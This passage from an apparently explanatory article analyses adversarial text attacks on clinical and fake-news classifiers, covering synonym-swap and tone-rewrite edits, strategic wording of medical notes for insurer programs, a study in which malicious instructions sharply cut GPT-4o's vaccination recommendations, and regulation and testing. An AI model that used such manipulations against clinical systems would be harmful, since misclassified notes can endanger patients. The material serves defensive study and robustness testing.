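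These certificates are weaker than a full proof. They cover changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the original and could influence which words are kept. The calculation also replaces one unknown factor with an estimate that assumes two events are independent. Finally, the proof holds only if a hidden word has no effect on the copies, but the program replaces the word with a synonym, so the copies still depend on it.

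In a separate test of the same defence on Vicuna, an open model, TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of the single-sentence reviews and DeepWordBug on 31.2%. The defence also takes a lot of computation for routine use. Generating the copies without a language model made the process about 6.8 times faster than an earlier method, but the classifier still has to label hundreds of copies to certify one text.

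## Consequences for hospitals and other safety-critical uses

No defence stops every edit, so the damage an edit can do depends largely on how a hospital uses the classifier's labels. A wrong label hurts a patient only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and nobody notices the error in time.

### From a wrong label to a harmed patient

Suppose a classifier sorts nursing notes so that a doctor reads the most worrying ones first. An edit that changes a note's label from "deteriorating" to "stable" moves it down the list. If the doctor reads every note by the end of the shift, the patient waits a few hours longer. But if the hospital shows the doctor only notes labelled "deteriorating", perhaps nobody reads it.

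| Classifier's task | Possible harm from a flipped label | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking notes by urgency | A patient who is getting worse waits longer | Alarms on heart rate and blood pressure, which don't depend on the note |
| Finding drug side effects in reports | Safety staff never read the report | Laboratory results, or other reports of the same effect |
| Assigning billing codes | The insurer pays the wrong amount, and a false diagnosis stays in the record | A coder's review, or a later correction and repayment |
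| Sorting patients' comments | A complaint about unsafe care goes into the file of compliments | A rule that staff read every comment mentioning an injury |

Safety staff often check only the reports that a classifier selects, so they catch its false alarms but not its misses. In one such miss, a classifier stopped detecting an adverse drug event after Mondal's attack changed "clozapine" to "clozapinum". Staff could also read a random sample of the rejected reports, but the sample has to be large. If the classifier has wrongly rejected 50 of 10,000 reports, a sample of 100 has about a 61% chance of containing none of them.

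A second data source can reveal what a classifier missed if it measures the same thing. A blood test can detect an enzyme released during rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breakdown in Mondal's example, but it can't show that a classifier misread a complaint about a rude doctor.

Hospitals can also limit how they use labels. If staff use a label only to bring a patient's review forward, never to delay or cancel it, a patient wrongly labeled "stable" is still reviewed after the usual wait. This protection is incomplete when staff are short, because reviewing some patients earlier delays others.

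A person who reviews the classifier's label may not notice the problem either, since seeing the label first may incline them to accept it. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, warn that attackers could manipulate a clinical system even with a human in the loop. Their experiments used medical images, but the warning also applies to text.

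### Who could edit the text, and why

A note's author has the best opportunity to choose its words, and in the United States the author's employer may also have a financial reason to influence how a program classifies the note. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, discusses this incentive. Insurers use automated fraud detectors to help decide whether to pay claims, and some have begun to require text or images as proof that a claim is valid. Healthcare providers already shape their records to get claims approved, and some upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed.

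Someone can influence an insurer's program without making a false statement. In a 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues cite the Endocrine Society, whose website advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity because insurers would probably refuse to pay. It recommended billing instead for the specific conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure, and all of these codes could be true. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone could do the same with medical text by choosing words that are individually truthful but together produce an unusually high payment.

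Wording of this kind is hard to detect by checking meaning, because if a doctor writes the note with the insurer's program in mind, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The billing department also learns from each decision. Each approval or refusal is a label, so a company that submits thousands of claims has a slow form of hard-label access to the insurer's program.

The 2019 article also shows how someone might lower a patient's predicted risk of opioid abuse by rewording a note. The program rates the risk as high when the note records a history of "back pain and chronic alcohol abuse", but low when the wording is changed to "lumbago and chronic alcohol dependence". Finlayson and colleagues present this as an illustration with a hypothetical risk program, not as an experiment. The real attack shown in the same figure was on a photograph of a mole.

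The illustration is also a questionable synonym swap. "Lumbago" is an old name for lower back pain, so that change barely affects the meaning. But alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence were separate diagnoses in the American psychiatric manual until 2013, and dependence was usually the more serious one. The reworded note may therefore describe a patient at higher risk, which would make a low rating even more wrong than it looks.

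Someone might make such an edit to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs the opioid OxyContin but expects the insurer's program to refuse it. The doctor could type phrases into the record that guarantee approval. This would correct a bad decision if the doctor is right, but would remove a safeguard against addiction and overdose if not.

Other people have different access and different reasons:

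- Patients write their own messages and complaints, and may exaggerate to get a faster answer.
- Insurers would save money if a program rejected more claims.
- A transcription company's employee could alter a summary before it reaches the hospital.
- Whoever controls a language model's instructions can do more damage without touching the note. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used malicious instructions to reduce the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended vaccination from 88% to 6%.

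One defence against tampering is to store a hash of the note when its author signs it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one letter will almost certainly change the code. Finlayson and colleagues suggest comparing the original hash with that of the data the program receives, to show whether the data had changed in between. This would detect changes by the transcription employee only if the hospital computed the hash before that person handled the text. It would not detect a doctor choosing the words strategically from the start. Hospitals would also need to record legitimate corrections, because these change the hash too.

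### Edits that nobody intended

Finlayson and colleagues emphasise that the noise in their altered mole photograph had almost no chance of occurring by accident. Small changes to text, however, can easily occur in ordinary writing. One nurse may describe a patient as "comfortable" and another may describe the same patient as "settled", and anyone can mistype a drug name.

Dictation software can confuse words that sound alike, such as "hypotension" and "hypertension", which mean low and high blood pressure. It can also miss a short word, so that "no acute distress" becomes "acute distress". These errors change what the note says, so the hospital needs to correct the transcript, and making the classifier more robust would not help.

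Copying causes at least two kinds of error. A clinician who pastes yesterday's note into today's record may leave "comfortable" in place after the patient has got worse, so a label that is correct for the text is wrong for the patient. Copying from a PDF can also introduce unusual characters, because some documents store the "fi" in "fibrillation" as a single symbol. The word looks normal on the screen, but the classifier may receive different tokens. Replacing the symbol with separate letters before classification can prevent this.

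Translators constantly choose between near-synonyms. A Spanish note that describes a patient as "tranquilo" could become "calm", "relaxed" or "settled" in English. If the classifier weights these words very differently, the patient's label may depend on who translated the note. In a hospital that translates only some patients' notes, the classifier could therefore make more errors for patients who speak a particular language, even if nobody has attacked the system.

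Most accidental edits probably don't change the prediction, since attackers have to search for edits that do. But hospitals produce a lot of text. If one in a thousand ordinary rewordings flipped a label, 100,000 reworded notes would contain about 100 flips.

### The evidence comes from laboratories

Raja and Tuwani, Mondal and others tested their attacks on existing collections of clinical text, and no patient's treatment depended on the results. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet been found in healthcare, although simpler manipulation of insurance claims was very common. That statement is more than seven years old, so it is weak evidence about the systems hospitals have installed since.

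Laboratory attacks can prove that harmful edits exist for a particular classifier, but they can't show how often someone will try to use them, whether that person will have enough access, or how many wrong labels the staff will miss. An experiment that gives the attacker the model's scores and unlimited queries may overstate the risk to a hospital whose program is hidden from outsiders, but may understate the risk from an employee who knows how the program works.

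A lack of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because a note from which an attacker has deleted a word may look like an ordinary note that the classifier got wrong. The hospital would need to keep the original text, the edited text and the classifier's label to find out what had happened. Upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service or diagnosis than is justified, shows that some people have a motive to manipulate records, but it is not evidence that they search for adversarial synonyms.

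### Changing the tone of a news article

Fake news detection shows how the effect of an edit depends on the task. Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026), in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, used a language model to rewrite news articles in a different tone while keeping their facts. When they made real articles more negative and fake ones more positive, a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier's F1 score on political news fell from 81.33 to 59.82, though the test set had only 90 articles.

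A neutral tone was especially misleading for Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model that the researchers used without further training. It had correctly identified 22 of the 45 fake political articles. It classified 10 of those 22 as real after they were rewritten in a neutral tone, compared with four after a positive rewrite and two after a negative one, apparently because it used a calm tone as a cue that an article was real.

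Unlike synonym swaps, which are meant to preserve both facts and tone, these rewrites deliberately change the tone and may alter many sentences. They can still be adversarial examples for a fake-news detector, because a false claim remains false when stated calmly. For a sentiment classifier, the same rewrite would normally change the correct label, so a changed prediction would not be an error.

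The rewrites did not always preserve the facts either. An expert compared 30 of them with the originals and found that all the neutral versions kept the facts intact, but only 70% of the negative ones did. Most of the failures were altered quotations. Tahmasebi and colleagues reduced the problem by converting every article to a neutral tone before both training and classification. A hospital might try this for a program that looks for diagnoses, but it would make no sense for one that measures sentiment.

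### What the rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act treats accidents and attacks separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from interaction with people. This seems to cover a nurse's typos. Another paragraph requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that developers must address where appropriate.

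It is less clear how that paragraph applies to a doctor who words a note strategically, since the doctor has permission to write the note and may never have tampered with the program. The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no minimum accuracy after an attack, and it calls on the Commission to encourage better ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and discusses what technical standards will need to settle.

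These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

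The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body to assess it, as most AI-enabled devices do. A hospital program that only sorts compliments from complaints would probably fall outside this group. The rules may change again, because the Commission has proposed making medical device law the main framework for AI-enabled devices.

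If a system is already on the market by the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore keep using an old, vulnerable classifier for years after the rules take effect.

In the United States, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues provides common names for attacks and defences, but NIST describes it as voluntary guidance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) what developers should submit when they seek permission to market an AI-enabled device. In July 2026 this guidance was still a draft, marked "Not for implementation", and the final version was on the FDA's B-list, the lower-priority part of its agenda. US law generally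 excludes billing and other administrative software from the definition of a device, so the guidance would not cover a program that only assigns billing codes.

The FDA's related final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a developer describes future changes to a device's software in advance. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each one. This might make it easier to retrain a classifier after someone discovers a new attack. Hospitals could still be slow to install the update. The 2018 paper notes that as late as 2013, most American hospitals used a version of the disease codes published in 1978.

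Rules could go further and ban vulnerable programs until developers fix them. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this might do more harm than good, because full robustness is still far off and the programs could improve care for millions of people. They also worry that early rules might target the wrong threats. They prefer smaller steps, such as adding protections like the stored hash to existing laboratory regulations. Their argument is strongest for programs whose mistakes staff can catch and reverse, and weaker for a program that decides without human review which notes will go unread.

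### Testing a classifier before use

A hospital can test its own system without waiting for these rules. A useful test starts with edits that occur in its own records, such as common typos, local abbreviations, dictation errors and different translations of the same note. Clinicians can add words they consider interchangeable in that type of document. The testers should then search for harmful edits, using only the access a realistic attacker would have. For a billing program, that might mean seeing only approvals and refusals.

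Clinicians need to label the edited notes without seeing the originals or the classifier's output, because some edits will have changed the correct label. Notes on which the clinicians disagree can't be used to count errors, but they are good examples of notes the classifier should leave to a person.

Evaluations should report errors with different consequences separately. Suppose two classifiers each label 980 of 1,000 edited notes correctly, and 50 of the notes are urgent. The first misses 2 urgent notes and calls 18 routine notes urgent, while the second misses 18 urgent notes and calls 2 routine notes urgent. Both are 98% accurate, but the first misses 4% of urgent notes and the second misses 36%.

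To be reasonably confident that a classifier misses fewer than one urgent note in 1,000, a hospital would need to test it on roughly 3,000 urgent notes and find no misses. If the true rate were one in 1,000, that test would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. If clinicians agreed as rarely as they did in Nagoor and colleagues' study, they would have to label about 28,000 notes to get 3,000 with unanimous labels. Even then, the result would apply only to edits like those in the test, and an attacker would look for different ones.

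The test should also cover abstention, where the classifier gives no label and sends the note to a person. Suppose the linear classifier used earlier abstains whenever its probability of "positive" is between 0.3 and 0.7. It then sends both the note "pleasant, comfortable, mild pain" (0.65) and the version with "settled" (0.45) to a person. With the synonym sets used earlier, an attacker has to change three words to get a "negative" label without review, as in "amiable, settled, mild soreness" (0.29).

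Abstention works best against accidental edits, which are unlikely to combine to make the classifier confident in the wrong label. An attacker can keep editing until it is, as HotFlip did with the article about Soweto. Having the classifier abstain over a wider range of scores makes this harder but sends more notes to staff, so the hospital also has to measure how many notes staff can read in time.
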